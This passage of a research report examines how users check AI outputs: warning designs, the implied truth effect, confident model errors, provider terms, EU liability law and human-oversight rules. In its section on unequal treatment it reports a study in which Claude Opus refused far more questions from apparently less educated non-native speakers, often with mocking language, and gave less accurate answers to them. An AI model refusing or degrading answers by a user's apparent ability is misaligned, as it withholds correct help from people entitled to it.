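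Users can reasonably treat a missing warning as evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a system warns about 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 895 have no warning and 40 of these, or 4.5%, are wrong, so users are right to trust them more than the average answer. But if the system has turned warnings off in a subject where it rates the user as strong, 10% of the unmarked answers are wrong, more than twice as many as the user might expect. Adapting to the user makes a missing warning harder to interpret, because it could mean that the answer is probably right or that the user can probably judge it.

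Researchers don't seem to have tested the implied truth effect directly on AI answers, but there are hints of it in two studies. One participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a test of a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, said people might assume the unhighlighted text was fine. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

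*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), a study of 148 people, found that removing doubtful content from an answer, or making it vaguer, led to more trust than highlighting it. This could be a form of the implied truth effect, but an answer without its doubtful claims may also deserve more trust. The implied truth effect could also be reversed. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, messages about other subjects seem to have discouraged people from consulting the AI in biology, where no message appeared.

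The headline research suggests a remedy. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", the implied truth effect disappeared and even slightly reversed. People could now see that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. An adaptive system could similarly show when it has not checked an answer, or when warnings are off because of the user's profile. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, tested a similar design that coloured every phrase of an answer to show how factual it was likely to be. People preferred this design to one without colours, trusted it more and found accuracy easier to check, though more trust is only useful if the colours are accurate.

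### Errors the model is confident about

A system that warns only when the model's confidence is low will miss the errors that the model makes confidently. In the example above, these are the 40 wrong answers with no warning. Even if the system knows that the user is weak in the subject, it still won't warn about these errors.

Showing the confidence figure to users doesn't solve this. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

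Koch argues that a model's and a user's misplaced confidence compound each other. He cites a study of fact-checking in several languages, in which smaller models were less accurate than larger ones but more confident. He also cites evidence that leading models are poor at recognising medical questions that can't be answered. People who can only use a small model may therefore get worse answers with fewer warnings.

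How far this objection applies depends on what triggers the system's help.

| Design | What triggers the help | Does it use the model's own confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Should I Trust* | The AI's confidence compared with the user's estimated chance of being right | Yes |
| Buçinca and colleagues' trained system | The AI's uncertainty and how much the user enjoys effortful thinking | Yes |
| *Adjust for Trust* | The user's reported trust | Partly: it could argue for another option only if the model had sometimes chosen it |
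| Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding | The user's profile and the subject | Mainly for exceptions in strong domains |
| Collins and colleagues' second button | The user's and the model's scores in each subject | No |
| Modiste | The user's past errors on similar questions | No |
| Looking up citations or running tests | A missing case or a failed test | No |

Designs that don't use the model's confidence can respond to confident errors, but most of them also interrupt users over correct answers. For example, if a profile lists law as one of the user's weak subjects, every legal answer triggers a warning. Looking up citations is more precise, but it finds only invented cases, not bad reasoning about real ones. The worst case is a confident error in a subject where the system has overrated the user, because neither the model's confidence nor the profile would trigger a warning.

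### Unequal treatment

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models give worse answers when the user seems less educated or less fluent in English. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about science and some about common misconceptions, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users could be due to chance.

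Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions when the user's biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. In one refusal, the model described the question as outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers found many cases where the model refused these users but gave others the right answer to the same question. In effect, the model refused people based on their apparent ability, though nobody had designed it to, and this kept correct information from the people least able to find it elsewhere.

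All three models are now old. The researchers also acknowledge that the biographies, many of them written by a language model, were caricatures, and that people don't usually introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But later work has found unequal treatment without any biography. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Zhou and colleagues rated several aspects of each request's fluency, such as vocabulary and spelling, on a four-point scale. Each extra point on one of these aspects was associated with a response that scored 0.04–0.14 points higher for quality, out of five. For comparison, a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

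Another language model gave the grades, which correlated only moderately with people's grades (0.55). The model's grades also measured the quality of help with writing, so they don't show that less fluent users get more false answers.

Systems that infer expertise from wording could further disadvantage people who write awkward English. A Chinese cardiologist might get a worse answer about heart drugs because of her English, and then a warning she doesn't need. Letting users declare their expertise in a profile would avoid this mistake, but the profile could affect the answer as well as the warnings. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) used small language models to simulate users learning facts from larger models. The simulated users' accuracy was on average 10.5% lower when they learned from personalised models than from standard ones. Yang and Ma gave the model the profile together with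 the question and measured how often it intervened, but not whether its answers stayed accurate. It would be safer to have the model write the answer without seeing the profile, and to decide about warnings in a separate step.

Explicit profiles could also help expose unequal treatment. An auditor could swap profiles, as Yang and Ma did, and compare the accuracy of the answers and the number of warnings. Auditing a system that responds to users' wording takes more work, because the auditor has to produce many versions of the same request, as Zhou and colleagues did.

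The model's weaknesses also affect some users more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. A system that assumed the same error rate for every country would give too few warnings about Ethiopia. An Ethiopian user could probably catch many of those errors, but a foreigner planning a visit could not.

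### Who decides, and who sees the record?

Some users won't want a system to decide how much warning they need. An adult who asks for a recipe or an investment tip is risking their own dinner or savings, and may prefer to take that risk without delay. If the system withholds the answer because of a low competence score, it overrides their judgement about their own life based on evidence that may be wrong.

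But someone who doesn't realise that an answer is doubtful hasn't really chosen to take the risk. To respect users' choices, a system should generally warn them rather than refuse, because a warning informs them and still lets them decide. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted this kind of help. One said that a confidence label could show him "how much research I should put in myself". The case for leaving the decision to the user is weaker when an error would harm someone else, such as a lawyer's client or a doctor's patient.

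Designers could let people turn the warnings off, but those who overrate themselves may be the first to do so. One answer is to show users their results before offering the option, for example that they missed eight of ten planted errors, so that anyone who still turns the warnings off at least makes an informed choice.

Those results are sensitive, however. An employer could use them to decide whom to dismiss, and a patient's lawyer could use them against a doctor who had missed planted errors about drug doses. A list of people who can't recognise false medical claims would also be valuable to anyone selling fake cures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry more generally that storing details about users across conversations could lead chatbots to treat marginalised groups differently.

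Users can find mistakes in their profiles if they can see them. If they can also edit them freely, they can remove warnings by overstating their expertise, so a system might instead let them challenge a low score by taking another test. In Yang and Ma's design, storing the profile on the user's own device would not keep it from a provider that runs the model on its own servers, because the model needs the profile to decide when to intervene. Software on the device could make that decision instead, or send the provider only a setting such as "show warnings on employment law", which reveals much less than a list of missed errors.

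### Giving everyone the same warnings

Uniform safeguards, such as showing everyone the same warnings, avoid many of these problems because the system doesn't need to estimate or record anyone's competence. But experts then see warnings they don't need, and people who see too many warnings may stop paying attention to them (warning fatigue).

There is little direct evidence of warning fatigue with AI answers. The closest comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Code, in which people caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after many permission requests. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers, people's trust in the advice they read averaged 3.94 out of 5 over 378 responses. They evidently found the advice credible whichever disclaimer came with it, but this average doesn't show whether they had grown tired of disclaimers. Some warnings may also be redundant. In Warren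 and colleagues' experiment, the 5,151 participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever confidence or source label they saw, and also when they saw none.

A system can give fewer warnings without profiling its users if it decides whether to warn based on each answer. If every answer from the AI that is right 90% of the time carried a warning, only 10% of the warnings would be on wrong answers. The system that warns on about 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would give 105 warnings per 1,000 answers, and 60 of them (57%) would be on wrong answers. If each warning takes two minutes, an expert would spend 3.5 hours on them, compared with 33 hours if every answer carried a warning.

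A competence record could save that expert at most another 3.5 hours per 1,000 answers, which is a small benefit given the risks to privacy and fairness. The record could help a weak user more, because it would give the system a reason to warn about some of the 40 errors that the model makes confidently. To do so, however, the system would also have to add warnings to many right answers.

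## Who is expected to check AI outputs under providers' terms and the law?

An AI provider can usually decide for itself whether to build any of the safeguards described so far. Meanwhile, its terms of use give the job of checking to the user. OpenAI's consumer terms state: "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Anthropic's are stricter: "You should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy." ("Actions" are things the AI does for the user, such as booking a flight.)

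A company that builds a product on one of these models takes on the duty to check outputs and may pass part of it to its users. OpenAI's business terms make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating outputs. Anthropic's commercial terms, in an undated copy from a reseller, also require the customer to warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. If a bank builds a chatbot under such terms, some of the checking may fall to the bank's customers, who probably know the least about where the model goes wrong.

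Hardly anyone could follow these terms literally. Confirming every answer independently would take away most of the time saved by asking a chatbot, and users who checked by judgement alone might make the answers worse, as the novice in the earlier example did with a 95%-accurate AI. The terms make more sense as a way to decide who bears the loss from a wrong answer than as a description of what users can do.

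The companies' guidelines for how their models should behave give the models some of this work. Under a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should express uncertainty that would affect what the user does. The Spec ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It accepts that people will rely on AI much as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the AI is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is.

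These guidelines address a problem that the terms leave out, which is that users often have no reason to doubt an answer. But they are aims for training, not promises to the customer. If the model states a wrong drug dose without hedging, it has failed by its maker's standard, but under the terms the user should still have checked the dose.

### Design, guard, warn

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard through design, then guard against what remains, and only then warn about the rest. The maker of a paper shredder, for example, makes the slot too narrow for fingers, adds a switch that stops the blades when someone opens the lid, and puts a warning sticker beside the slot. The sticker comes last because it works only if people read it, understand it and act on it every time.

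Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act sets the same order for high-risk systems, and information and training for deployers come last. American tort law has moved in the same direction. The American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning, but under its 1998 revision, a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not enough if the manufacturer can reasonably design that risk out.

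By this standard, providers that rely mainly on a warning under the chat window have started with the measure that should come last. For a legal research tool, designing out the hazard could mean building citations only from records in a case database. A guard could look up every citation and block the ones it can't find. The warning would then cover the remaining hazards, such as a real case that doesn't support the argument.

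The order fits a general chatbot less well. A shredder's narrow slot still lets paper through, but a chatbot that withholds doubtful answers also withholds some right ones. The provider also can't list the hazards in advance, because the same product drafts leases and explains blood tests. A court will find it easy to decide whether the provider could have used a safer design to prevent invented citations, but very hard to decide this for a subtly unenforceable contract clause. Even when errors are hard to design out, the warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help users tell which answer is wrong, whereas the sticker on a shredder shows people where the blades are.

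### When a wrong answer is a defective product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It explicitly covers stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems, according to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

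Under the directive, courts consider instructions and labels when deciding how much safety people could expect, but according to a recital, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers also can't use their terms to exclude liability to an injured person. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a provider could argue that a user who never checked the output should bear some of the loss.

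It isn't clear that a wrong answer counts as a defect. The directive treats software as a product but not information, so it doesn't cover the content of an e-book, for instance. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the physical paper.

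A provider could argue that its chatbot's answer is information too. The injured user could reply that a newspaper prints what an author wrote, whereas the software generates the answer, so a tendency to generate dangerous answers is a fault in the software. The user's argument seems stronger, but no court has yet applied the new directive. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so someone who lost money because of a chatbot's bad tax advice would need another legal route.

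### Three rulings

Courts have so far given different answers about who should have checked AI outputs, mostly because the facts of the cases differed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case of the six invented citations, the judge saw nothing improper in using AI for research but held the lawyers to their duty to make sure their filings were accurate.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia placed the duty to check a chatbot's answers on the deployer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct rule, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found it there. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian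 dollars in damages.

Warnings helped the provider in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. He had looked into it and never published it.

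The lawyers had a professional duty and could have looked up the cases, while the airline knew its own policy far better than its customer did. This is a sensible way to divide the work of checking, but three rulings are too few to establish a general rule. *Moffatt* comes from a small-claims tribunal and *Walters* from a trial court, so neither binds other courts. *Walters* also doesn't settle the harder case of a user who believes a false output, since the journalist recognized that the output was false, which most users in the experiments failed to do.

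### The AI Act's overseers

The AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them at work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

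Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause on automation bias as merely a duty to add a paragraph about it to the manual. The clause itself applies only to providers, but they control just some of the causes. Providers design the interface, while deployers decide how many cases each person reviews in a day and how much training they get. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty because Article 26 requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and support.

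Awareness may not help much anyway, since wrong advice lowered the scores of even the trained physicians in Pakistan. A provider trying to avoid a fine could also push overseers to reject too many outputs, which Laux and Ruschemeier warn would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would confirm 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% would get past both. But police, border and asylum authorities may skip this requirement where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

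Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this to taking measures "to support the development of AI literacy", with no need to guarantee any level in any individual. The stated reason is the burden on companies, especially small ones. Since training has shown little clear effect on how well people catch errors, the loss to users may be small, but employers now have less reason to find out whether their training works.

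The Omnibus also postponed Article 14. The table shows when each rule applies.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; weaker version since 27 July 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, for products that reach the market after that date |
| Human oversight (Article 14), for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14), for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

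Article 14 does not apply to high-risk systems placed on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Most of the people in this report's experiments would not benefit from these two articles. The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems in the EU are high-risk, and a general chatbot that someone consults about a rash is not normally among them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definition of a deployer, which also excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Nobody has to train these users, but they are still expected to check outputs under the terms of use.

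### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can then adopt a flawed tool and point to the human overseer as the safeguard. If the tool wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the caseworker who approved the decision is blamed instead of the vendor and the managers who chose the tool.

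The evidence supports much of the first step, but not for every task. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, people corrected most of an AI's errors when classifying birds, a task they were good at. Government algorithms often predict things overseers can't see, such as whether a defendant will break the terms of release. In Noti and Chen's experiment on that task, people who always saw the algorithm's estimate did worse than the algorithm alone. Green's objection is therefore strongest where overseers have no better information than the algorithm and little time to use it.

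One reply is that naming a human keeps someone accountable. A claimant can ask an official for reasons and appeal to the official's superior, and nobody can discipline software. An official may also catch obvious errors, such as a decision based on another person's file, even if they miss subtle ones.

This is a good reason to have a human involved, but it doesn't show that the human catches errors. In Mosier, Skitka and Heers's study, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Blaming an overseer who couldn't have known better is also unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It would be fairer to hold the manager who chose the tool and set the caseload responsible, because the manager can change both.

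Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the tool. This proposal still allows for naming a responsible person, so the two positions differ mainly on whether a human's presence is enough without evidence that the human helps.

### Evidence that a human check works

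It is difficult to prove afterwards that automation bias caused a particular mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely shows bias, since anyone can make a mistake, and that re-running the process as an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to depend on experts who review the conditions of the work, including the time stamps on decisions. If an official approved 200 benefit decisions in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, an expert could reasonably conclude that nobody read the files.

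A regulator could ask for better evidence before anything goes wrong. The number of times people override the AI is easy to collect but shows very little. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Staff could override 50 decisions, which is the ideal number, and still raise the total to 80 mistakes if they overrode 10 of the wrong decisions and 40 of the right ones.

The agency could instead plant errors among ordinary cases, as an adaptive system might do to test its user. It should run the test under a normal workload and compare the final decisions with what the AI would have decided alone.

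Such a test needs a fair number of planted errors. Suppose a hospital claims that its radiologists catch at least 80% of an AI's mistakes. Catching 45 of 50 planted errors wouldn't quite establish the claim, because the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. Catching 90 of 100 would, because the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%. Ten radiologists could share the 100 errors, but the result would describe the group, and one radiologist who misses nearly everything could go unnoticed.

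Planted errors can test overseers only where people agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider sets a fairness threshold requiring women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's. If the tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts this result may have missed unfair treatment or may have sensibly judged that the numbers are too small to show it. For decisions like these, a regulator could test whether overseers notice clear mistakes, such as the rejection of a candidate who met every requirement, but not whether they judge close cases correctly.
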